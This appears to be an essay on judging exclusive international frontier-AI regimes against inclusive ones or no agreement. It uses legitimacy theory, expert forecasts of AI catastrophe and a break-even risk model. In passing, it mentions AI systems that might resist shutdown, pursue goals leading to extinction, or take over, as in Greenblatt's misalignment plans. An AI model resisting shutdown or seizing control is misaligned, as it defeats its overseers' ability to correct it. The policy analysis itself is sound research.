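# Judging AI Regimes When the Danger of the Alternatives Is Disputed

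## How an exclusive AI regime is judged against its alternatives

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these systems, and governments have begun to argue about who else may build them. Some proposals for international control would let a few states develop frontier AI and bar the rest. Their defenders argue that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and that a few closely watched developers are less likely to cause one than many unwatched ones. If they are right, the ban also protects the excluded states.

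A milder form of this dispute is already under way. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, reported that the G7 was discussing access to American models for "trusted partners" while China's top diplomat was calling for a global organization for AI cooperation. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complained that the rest of the world has little say in how anyone builds, tests or governs AI. A rule about who may build frontier AI would go further. If Washington and Beijing agreed that nobody else may train a frontier system, for the safety of all, and told Brazil and Kenya so, a Kenyan minister could accept the aim and still ask which alternatives the ban was compared with and how anyone knows that it makes Kenya safer than they would.

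The Kenyan minister would be looking at an exclusive regime, an international arrangement under which a few states may develop frontier AI and the others, the excluded states, may not. The obvious precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which let five states keep nuclear weapons and required its other parties to renounce them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a counterpart for AI, along with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a US-led project in which allied governments and companies would build frontier systems together. The case for the allied project is that, if several democratically accountable governments formed it, its right to decide for humanity would be less open to doubt than that of a company or a single country. It would probably also be safer, because the largest training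 runs would take place at one site and several parties would take part in each decision. These advantages would still leave states outside the alliance excluded.

An inclusive regime applies the same development rules to all member states and gives all of them a say. Those rules could be strict, such as a ban for everybody on training systems above a certain size. The remaining option is no agreement, in which states and companies develop AI without binding common limits, and this is closest to the present situation.

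People who design treaties can skip the minister's question by assuming an answer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), for example, assumes that signatories regard the risk from AI as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. It bases this on the fact that a plurality of leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement to that effect, and on the expectation that states willing to negotiate limits would probably share the view. The assumption is reasonable for a treaty among willing states, but it doesn't justify imposing the ban on a state that never shared the belief.

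The disagreement is also hard to settle because there are no past cases to consult. A fire insurer faces ordinary risk. It does not know which houses will burn, but it has decades of claims, and a rival with the same records would arrive at nearly the same rate. Nobody has such records for worlds in which states raced to build ever stronger AI. Expert estimates of the chance of a catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the experts also disagree about the mechanism, for example whether developers would notice a dangerous system in time to stop it. This situation is called deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model linking actions to outcomes or the probabilities in it.

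### The right to rule

Whether a few states may impose a ban on the others is a question of legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it does have that right. The normative sense is the one that matters for judging a regime. When an institution is legitimate in this sense, those who run it are morally justified in making rules and penalizing violations. Those under the rules have reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that do not depend on liking each rule. For example, a club member who agreed to the club's rules has such a reason to follow even a rule he finds silly.

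An exclusive AI regime requires the states it excludes to accept a lot. A ban is not legitimate just because an excluded state such as Kenya obeys it out of fear or self-interest. A legitimate regime would give Kenya a reason to comply even with a ruling it thinks mistaken. Langvatn (2025), in *What Is It We Disagree about When We Disagree about the Legitimacy*, prefers to define a legitimate institution as one worthy of support, cooperation and obedience. Langvatn points out that calling an institution legitimate both praises it and implies that it has certain qualities or achieves certain things, which may be false. For an exclusive AI regime, this factual claim is mostly about danger.

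Legitimacy is a lower bar than justice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people disagree too much about justice to use it as a shared test, and that refusing to support institutions that are unjust would be self-defeating, because progress toward justice needs working institutions. So an excluded state can show that the regime is unfair without showing that it is illegitimate.

Buchanan and Keohane do not require every state to consent to an institution, since that would give tyrannies a veto. But they strongly presume that an institution is illegitimate without the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, though a few such states may decline. An exclusive regime that barred dozens of democracies against their will would therefore be presumed illegitimate. Even if those democracies signed, the presumption might remain. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a weak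 democracy's membership of the World Trade Organization is hardly voluntary because staying out would do it so much harm, and a state that gave up frontier AI for fear of losing its chip supply would be in much the same position.

### Three conditions

Alongside democratic consent, Buchanan and Keohane propose three conditions on what an institution does. One, minimal moral acceptability, requires that it not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, liberty and subsistence. Barring others from frontier AI does not obviously violate any of these rights, but enforcing the ban could. A regime that cut off a country's food imports until it closed a data centre would struggle to meet this condition.

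Institutional integrity fails when an institution shows a pattern of egregious departures from its own procedures or major goals. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while it was under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his cronies, and the most damning charge was that the UN's overseers had not followed their own accountability procedures. An exclusive AI regime would fail similarly if its members barred everyone else in the name of safety and then skipped their own safety tests to get ahead of each other.

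Most of the dispute about AI falls under comparative benefit. An institution does not have to be the best one imaginable. Its legitimacy comes into question if there is an alternative that meets all of the following:

- it is itself an institutional arrangement;
- it would provide significantly greater benefits;
- it is feasible;
- the parties could move to it without excessive transition costs;
- it satisfies minimal moral acceptability.

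A critic shows very little against an exclusive regime by arguing that an inclusive one would do slightly better, or by proposing a far better one that the leading AI states would never join. Feasibility will probably be the most contested point, because the states that could make an inclusive regime infeasible by refusing to join are the ones an exclusive regime favours.

Having no agreement is not an institution, so it serves as the baseline rather than as a rival. According to Buchanan and Keohane, people have reason to support global institutions because these provide benefits that nobody could otherwise obtain. The choice of comparison can strongly affect the result, as an argument about the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, shows. In *The International Criminal Court Is Legitimate Enough to Deserve Support* (2019), deGuzman and Kelly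 held that the court meets the comparative benefit condition fairly easily, because the alternative is often complete impunity. Defenders of an exclusive AI regime argue in the same way when they compare it only with no agreement. If that baseline is bad enough, nearly any regime passes, including one that is much worse than an inclusive regime would have been.

Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, objects that Buchanan and Keohane never settle whose benefits count. Schaffer's example is a body that prevents irregular migration, which might benefit governments at both ends of the route but harm the migrants. The objection is perhaps half as strong for AI, because a catastrophe on the scale in question would hardly spare the excluded states, so they share in whatever safety the regime provides. But they do not share the costs equally. *International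 Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* takes the economic benefit of unrestricted AI development to be a substantial and sustained rise in growth rates. Under an exclusive regime, members could keep pursuing that growth with their own systems, while excluded states would have to buy access or go without.

Buchanan and Keohane treat the three conditions as "counting principles", a term they take from the philosopher John Rawls. The more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Failing one condition weakens the claim but does not necessarily end it.

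### When the alternative is grim enough

They also allow that, in extraordinary circumstances, people could reasonably regard an institution as legitimate even if it failed one or two of the conditions. This might be so if no feasible and accessible alternative institution exists, the noninstitutional alternative is "sufficiently grim", and there is reason to believe that the institution has the resources and political will to correct its fault. An institution without integrity might qualify, for example, if it gave important protection to basic human rights and the alternatives to relying on it were even less acceptable. But success at gradually freeing up trade would not excuse human rights abuses.

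This concession excuses an exclusive regime only if having no agreement would end in disaster, an inclusive regime is out of reach, and the regime intends to correct its fault. A defender who convinces everybody that disaster would follow still has to show that an inclusive regime is out of reach. A regime that intends to keep its fault for good, such as one whose members exempt themselves from inspection with no plan to end the exemption, does not meet the last condition.

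Buchanan and Keohane do not quantify "sufficiently" or specify who has to find the alternative grim. Maffettone and Ulas (2019), in *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence*, address a related problem, starting from Buchanan's later view that the criteria for an institution's legitimacy emerge from a public process of agreement. They argue that a severe and near danger can justify a much simpler process, but only if people widely recognize the danger. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, the World Health Organization publicly shamed governments that ignored its advice and, without a mandate, issued travel warnings for parts of China, Hong Kong and Canada. States went along with it. By May the outbreak was under control, and in 2005 the states wrote the emergency powers into the International Health Regulations.

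Maffettone and Ulas deny that climate institutions could claim the same latitude, because politicians still dispute the severity of climate change even though the science is clear. They add that going along with an institution does not help legitimize its new powers if it manufactured the alarm to get them. By their test, AI looks much more like climate change than like SARS, and it is a harder case in one respect because the experts disagree too.

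The estimate of danger thus affects the judgment twice. The main benefit of an exclusive regime is a lower chance of catastrophe, and the danger of catastrophe is also the excuse for the regime's other faults. Someone who thinks that having no agreement would probably end in catastrophe will find the benefit large and the faults forgivable, while someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely will find the benefit small and the faults unexcused. Because an error in the estimate biases both parts of the judgment in the same direction, neither part can be used to check the other.

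A high estimate of the danger without an agreement supports any arrangement that would avert that danger, whether exclusive or inclusive. Choosing between an exclusive and an inclusive regime requires a further estimate of how much risk would remain under each. Members of the regime would hold much of the evidence for that estimate, which is one reason Buchanan and Keohane also place duties of transparency on institutions.

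### Conditions without weights

The best-known weakness of this standard is that it gives no verdict when its conditions conflict. Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, objects that counting principles leave no clear way to tell whether an institution is legitimate. DeGuzman and Kelly report that Buchanan himself later conceded that no theory fixes how much weight each criterion should get, or the threshold below which an institution deserves no support. For example, an exclusive AI regime might halve the danger of catastrophe but regularly break its own rules. It would do well on one condition and badly on another, and the standard offers no way to weigh the two.

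The best reply comes from deGuzman and Kelly, who accept both problems and doubt that anyone will solve them soon. They say an assessment can be useful without being conclusive, because arguing about an institution's legitimacy brings out what people want the institution for and can improve its mandate and procedures. This is convincing for the International Criminal Court, which was seventeen years old when they wrote and which states can support more or less as its record develops. It is less convincing for a ban on frontier AI, because an excluded state has to decide whether to stop building or carry on, and if a trial period ends in catastrophe, reform is no longer possible. Even so, the two sides can use the conditions to identify which facts they need to argue about, and in this case facts about danger bear on more of the conditions than any others do.

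People disagree about whether an exclusive regime should have to be better than an inclusive regime or only better than no agreement. If we take all three as the options, the question becomes how dangerous each one is.

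## Where estimates of catastrophe risk come from and how far apart they are

To compare an exclusive regime, an inclusive regime and no agreement, the Kenyan minister would need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe under each. Nobody seems to have published all three. Researchers have mostly asked people how likely an AI catastrophe is without specifying what governments do in the meantime, and the answers range from about zero to 99%. In some newer studies, researchers come closer to what the minister needs by asking how the risk changes if AI improves quickly, or if companies and governments take precautions.

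### The 2026 estimates

The newest large set of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) sends rounds of questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

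Forecasters had to say how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe directly, with the threshold again at a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered on two different assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical work. The median expert, whose answer has half of the others above it and half below, gave these probabilities:

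| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five over the longer periods and by about twelve before 2030. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that a smaller AI-driven disaster, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, would happen by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

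The medians don't show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts to uncertainty within each expert's own answer and about half to differences between experts. So even if the whole panel adopted one expert's forecast, about half of the variation would remain.

Merging the table's two rows into one probability requires knowing how likely rapid progress is, and LEAP's figure for that is easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) originally presented 23% as the probability of rapid progress, and the Institute corrected the passage after readers objected. The question was what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the closest to reality, and the average answer was 23%.

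Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported much higher estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each kind they knew something about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was within five years. If organizations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, the study estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm for 18 of the 24 kinds. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. LEAP's median expert gave 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress.

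Much of the difference probably comes from the word "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at a million deaths, $100 billion of financial loss or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. Hurricane Katrina passed the $100 billion mark in damage. The threshold matters a lot, since LEAP's panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 1% to 5% but the chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage at 62%. The eighteen risks of 10% don't add up to near certainty, because the disasters overlap and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one would happen.

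The Delphi panel may also lean toward worry, because some experts nominated themselves and panelists rated only the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In any case, a defender of an exclusive regime would be wrong to cite the 21.5% as the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, because it is an estimate for a different event.

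### Attempts to settle the disagreement

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces the Institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters predicted disasters, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other. It ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organizers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, on the theory that looking for the truth is the best way to do that. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, using the same threshold as LEAP, and the median AI expert gave 12%. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

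By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters badly. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But the experts had been too optimistic about clean energy, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change.

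The correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-run risk was close to zero, so accuracy gives little reason to believe one estimate for 2100 over another. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, so the rapid row of LEAP's table deserves more weight than either would have given it in 2022. Checking the forecasts against what happened is much less informative about what powerful AI would do once built.

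That was a large part of the dispute in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a project the Institute ran in April and May 2023 with eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven who were skeptical. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as one of the world's most important problems. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that leaves either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for a million years. This is a much narrower outcome than the tournament's catastrophe. Over eight weeks the median skeptic's estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's from 25% to 20%.

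Lack of effort does not seem to explain why the two groups stayed so far apart. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the near future also explain little of the gap. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. The question that would bring the groups closest together was whether outside evaluators would find AI systems capable of dangerous autonomy, including the ability to resist being shut down. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

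The two groups also disagreed about the longer term, including how long AI would take to far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species, and they put more trust in long chains of theoretical reasoning. The groups came much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, such as a large fall in population or well-being. The median was then 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the worried. So they disagree partly about when things will go wrong and which bad outcome to expect.

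*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes a similar divide among 111 AI experts. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster.) Some regard AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others regard it as an agent that may come to resist control. The least worried knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would be a good start. That may be right, but people who worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, and only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied. The skeptics in the Institute's project spent 80 hours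 on the subject and remained skeptical.

People who work on the problem professionally also disagree. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety who were about to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power over its future before 2100. The median was 25%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Such a summit attracts worried people, which helps explain the high median but not the spread. Some of the spread may come from the question's wording, since several respondents thought that a future in which AI held the power could still be good.

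### A level of risk and a reduction in risk

The minister could accept one of these figures and still not know whether to accept the ban. Nearly all of them are estimates of how high the risk is, but the case for a regime depends on how much the regime would reduce that risk. A regime that lowers the risk from 20% to 19% does half as much good as one that lowers it from 3% to 1%. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous but that a treaty would barely help therefore has less reason to support the treaty than a moderate who thinks it would work.

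The risk without the regime is the counterfactual risk, the probability of catastrophe if the regime being judged did not exist. Most surveys do not measure that either. Anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe has to take some view of what governments will do, and the answer is an average over the possibilities:

reported risk = (chance of an agreement × risk with it) + (chance of no agreement × risk without it)

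Suppose one forecaster thinks a strong agreement has a 50% chance of happening, and that the risk of catastrophe is 2% with it and 20% without it, which averages to 11%. Another thinks the risk is 11% with or without an agreement. Both would report 11% in a survey, even though the first believes an agreement would cut the risk by 18 percentage points.

Forecasters build policy into their estimates. In the Institute's 2023 project, six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that round closed, the American government suspended all foreigners' access to two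 of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had already been released. An estimate that is low because the forecaster expects governments to intervene is not an argument against intervention.

LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios at least vary one condition. If a regime did nothing but turn rapid progress into slow progress, the table implies a benefit of eight percentage points by 2100. But the scenarios don't specify why progress is slow. If the technology turned out to be hard, nobody could build the dangerous systems in secret, whereas states holding back under a treaty could stop doing so. An exclusive regime might not slow its members at all, since it may be meant to let a few careful developers carry on while everyone else stops. LEAP's scenarios also do not distinguish rapid progress in two countries from rapid progress in twenty.

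Saeri and colleagues came a step closer by asking about precautions. Their experts repeated the whole exercise on the assumption that organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. The estimated chance of catastrophic harm, on the Delphi study's low threshold, fell for all 24 risks. Five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5%. These are four of the risks the experts rated most severe:

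| Kind of risk | No additional measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The fall in the last row is the most interesting for comparing regimes, because an agreement would be meant to stop racing. The smallest fall is for centralization of power, which an exclusive regime could well make worse. But the experts did not have a particular agreement in mind. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the measures short, and accept that different experts probably imagined different policies. They also did not ask which measures would work, so supporters of inclusive and exclusive regimes could each credit the whole reduction to the regime they prefer.

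### Forecasts that depend on policy

The clearest estimate of what specific policies would achieve covers only human-caused epidemics. In July 2025 the Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, for which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. If AI had that effect but two precautions were in place, the estimate was 0.4%. AI companies would keep their models proprietary, so that nobody could download them, and guard them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety rules. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen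 their customers and orders.

The precautions remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The estimate holds AI's abilities fixed and changes only the rules, as a comparison of regimes should. Neither precaution bars any state from building frontier AI, so the result supports common rules at least as well as it supports a ban on some states. The estimate assumes that companies and governments would put the precautions in place, and it covers only one route to disaster, with a threshold thousands of times lower than a tenth of humanity.

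The study also shows how quickly an unconditional risk estimate can go out of date. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, which most participants did not expect before 2030. The Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the 0.3% estimate was therefore probably too low when it was published, but the conditional estimates were still usable.

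No estimates for an international treaty or a pause are as systematic. The closest are Greenblatt's (2025) personal estimates, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, of the risk that AI systems take over under plans that require different amounts of political will. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation that allows about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B the American government secures a lead of one to three years, while under Plan C a leading company uses its own lead of a few months. Plan D leaves the work to a small team inside a company, and Plan E involves almost no effort. Greenblatt put the risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

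The difference of 68 points does not measure the benefit of an international regime, because the alternative to Plan A is unlikely to be Plan E. If the treaty failed, a company might still follow Plan C or D, and Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into making those two succeed. Besides limiting who may build AI, Plan A includes ten years of extensive safety work, which an exclusive or an inclusive regime could fund or neglect. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a commentary on a more recent proposal also called Plan A, the risk with any slowdown depends hugely on what people do with the time, so ten years are not automatically better than five.

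That newer Plan A is a detailed scenario in which states agree to slow AI down for most of the 2030s. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses an argument by the researcher Tom Davidson that a treaty like this could increase the risk. If the world kept building computer chips during the agreement and the agreement then collapsed, states would race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, with much more computing power than if they had never slowed down. The reviewer replies that researchers would also know more by then about how to keep AI under control, which would lower the risk. Nobody has measured either effect, so it is disputed whether the treaty would lower the risk or raise it. Both exclusive and inclusive regimes could collapse, but exclusive ones may be more likely to, since excluded states have less reason to keep an agreement alive.

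It would help to ask a panel for the risk with a treaty and the risk without one, but the difference between the two answers would still not be the treaty's effect. Houses with fire engines outside them burn more often than other houses, but not because of the engines. Similarly, states might sign a treaty only after a frightening accident, so forecasters who imagined a world with a treaty would also be imagining a more dangerous world.

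Something like this may lie behind a result in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Eight superforecasters estimated how much the answers to various questions would change their view of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The most informative question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% on a scale where 100% means knowing the outcome itself. A question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%. The low score could mean that the forecasters think restrictions are useless. It could equally mean that they think restrictions are very unlikely, or that the benefit of a restriction is roughly cancelled out by the bad news that governments had found one necessary. To isolate a regime's effect, a panel would have to hold the state of AI in some year fixed and ask for the risk under an exclusive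 regime, an inclusive regime and no agreement, much as the biology study did with its precautions.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such numbers. They make the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They start from a principle about legitimacy, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI because of a probability must then be able to justify the probability. A forecaster could do this by extrapolating from similar past events, by calculating from a theory, or by pointing to a good forecasting record.

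Insurers can estimate risk from past events. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate asteroid risk from theory, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to calculate the size that would ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable model exists for technological progress and politics.

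That leaves judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no record of past forecasts could show whom to trust, because scoring methods barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate rare dangers. A forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never says less than 1% would give 1% to a danger whose true chance is one in a million. Yet if the true probabilities of the events were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this forecaster would give the wrong probability for only one event in a hundred.

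G's minimum is ε = 0.01. On the events where G errs, its expected loss is on the order of ε under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and ε² under the Brier score, which uses the squared error. Averaged over all events, G's disadvantage shrinks to about ε² (a ten-thousandth of a point) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (a millionth) under the Brier score. Random variation in the scores is far larger, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Being fairly sure that F comes out ahead would therefore take on the order of 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) forecasts with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) with the Brier score.

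Those totals assume that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, much of the luck cancels out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. That is still far more than any tournament could collect from one person, so the same conclusion holds. The Institute's finding that accuracy on 38 questions had no relation to estimates of long-run risk is consistent with that conclusion. The Institute's results weaken another of the essay's claims, that anyone who gives weight to these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The essay based that claim on older research in other fields, but the Institute found that the superforecasters were no more accurate overall and considerably less accurate on AI.

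Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also rewards unsure forecasters for guessing high, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens suffers an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the possibility of underestimates because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. They conclude that governments should choose policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development, because restrictions would probably increase the risk.

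Molly Hickman, a co-author of the Institute's 2023 project who had since moved to the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the numbers. She argued that everybody makes claims about the future and that words such as "unlikely" mean very different things to different people, as a test on 23 NATO officers showed. Numbers also show how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers contradicted each other. This is a good defence of forecasting in general but does little for estimates of catastrophe by 2100, because the Ukraine question was settled within weeks and nobody will be able to check the estimates for 2100 in time. Numbers do not prevent misunderstanding either. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US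 Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

Hickman's better point is that Narayanan and Kapoor make estimates too. They call the risk neither urgent nor serious and say that restrictions would increase it, which raises the question of how much. A reader commenting under the essay argued similarly that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a policy that helps if the risk is negligible ought also to help if it is high. Both objections seem right. Doubts about the method count against a confident estimate of 0.1% as much as against one of 20%, and an excluded state that rejects a ban because the danger is unknowable cannot also assure its neighbours that its own AI project is safe.

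The burden of proof still applies despite this objection, but it settles less than it first appears to. It weighs against any regime that restricts AI when the alternative is no agreement. An exclusive regime and an inclusive one with strict limits would both restrict development, so the presumption in favour of freedom doesn't decide between them. But the exclusive regime restricts some states more than others, and its members would have to justify the difference.

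Another reader argued that AI risk has no baseline against which to measure reductions. Forecasters can sensibly estimate the chance of an asteroid disaster if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, and climate change has a reasonably clear path without any effort to cut emissions. But AI exists only through human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a good product. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far, because comparing regimes only requires describing the same world under two sets of rules, without imagining a world with no safety work. The biology study shows that people can give answers to questions of that kind.

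Such answers improve when there is something to measure. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial of how much AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results, and that the estimates converged notably once they had also seen each other's forecasts. Eight weeks of argument in the Institute's 2023 project had narrowed the differences far less. A trial like this cannot measure whether Washington and Beijing would keep their own safety rules after barring everyone else, and the reduction in risk from an exclusive regime depends heavily on that.

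## How the verdict changes with the risk number

An exclusive regime is worth having if it removes enough risk to outweigh the losses it causes, so the verdict depends on how much risk there was to begin with. Suppose a catastrophe would cause losses of 1,000 units, in some unit that lets people compare lives with money, and p is the counterfactual risk, here the risk with no agreement. An inclusive regime cuts p by 30% and causes losses of 5 units, mostly from inspections and delayed benefits. An exclusive regime cuts p by 60% and causes losses of 20 units, because the excluded states also give up the industries and independence that their own frontier AI would have brought.

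These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. People dispute whether an exclusive regime would cut the risk by more than an inclusive one, or at all. The example assumes, as defenders of the exclusive regime claim, that it would cut the risk by more, because a regime that had greater drawbacks and reduced the risk less would be worse at every value of p.

The expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe times its cost, plus the cost of the regime:

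- No agreement: 1000p
- Inclusive regime: 700p + 5
- Exclusive regime: 400p + 20

### Break-even risks

If p is zero, the losses are 0 with no agreement, 5 under the inclusive regime and 20 under the exclusive regime, so no agreement is best. As p rises, the loss grows fastest without an agreement and slowest under the exclusive regime. The break-even risk between two options is the counterfactual risk at which their losses are equal. For no agreement and the inclusive regime, 1000p = 700p + 5, so p ≈ 1.67%. For the inclusive and exclusive regimes, 700p + 5 = 400p + 20, so p = 5%. No agreement is therefore best below 1.67%, the inclusive regime between 1.67% and 5%, and the exclusive regime above 5%.

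The exclusive regime and no agreement also have a break-even risk, at 3.33%. If the risk is 4%, a defender of the exclusive regime who compares only those two can truthfully report that it is better, with a loss of 36 against 40, but the inclusive regime would have a loss of only 33.

Each of these thresholds follows the same formula:

break-even risk = extra cost ÷ (cost of a catastrophe × extra share of the risk removed)

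The thresholds depend on cost estimates, so people who agree about the danger can still reach different verdicts. If the exclusive regime cost 40 units instead of 20, its break-even with the inclusive regime would rise from 5% to 11.7%, and someone who puts the risk at 10% would switch from the exclusive regime to the inclusive one. A dispute between Kenya and Washington over what a ban costs Kenya can therefore affect the verdict as much as a dispute over how dangerous AI is.

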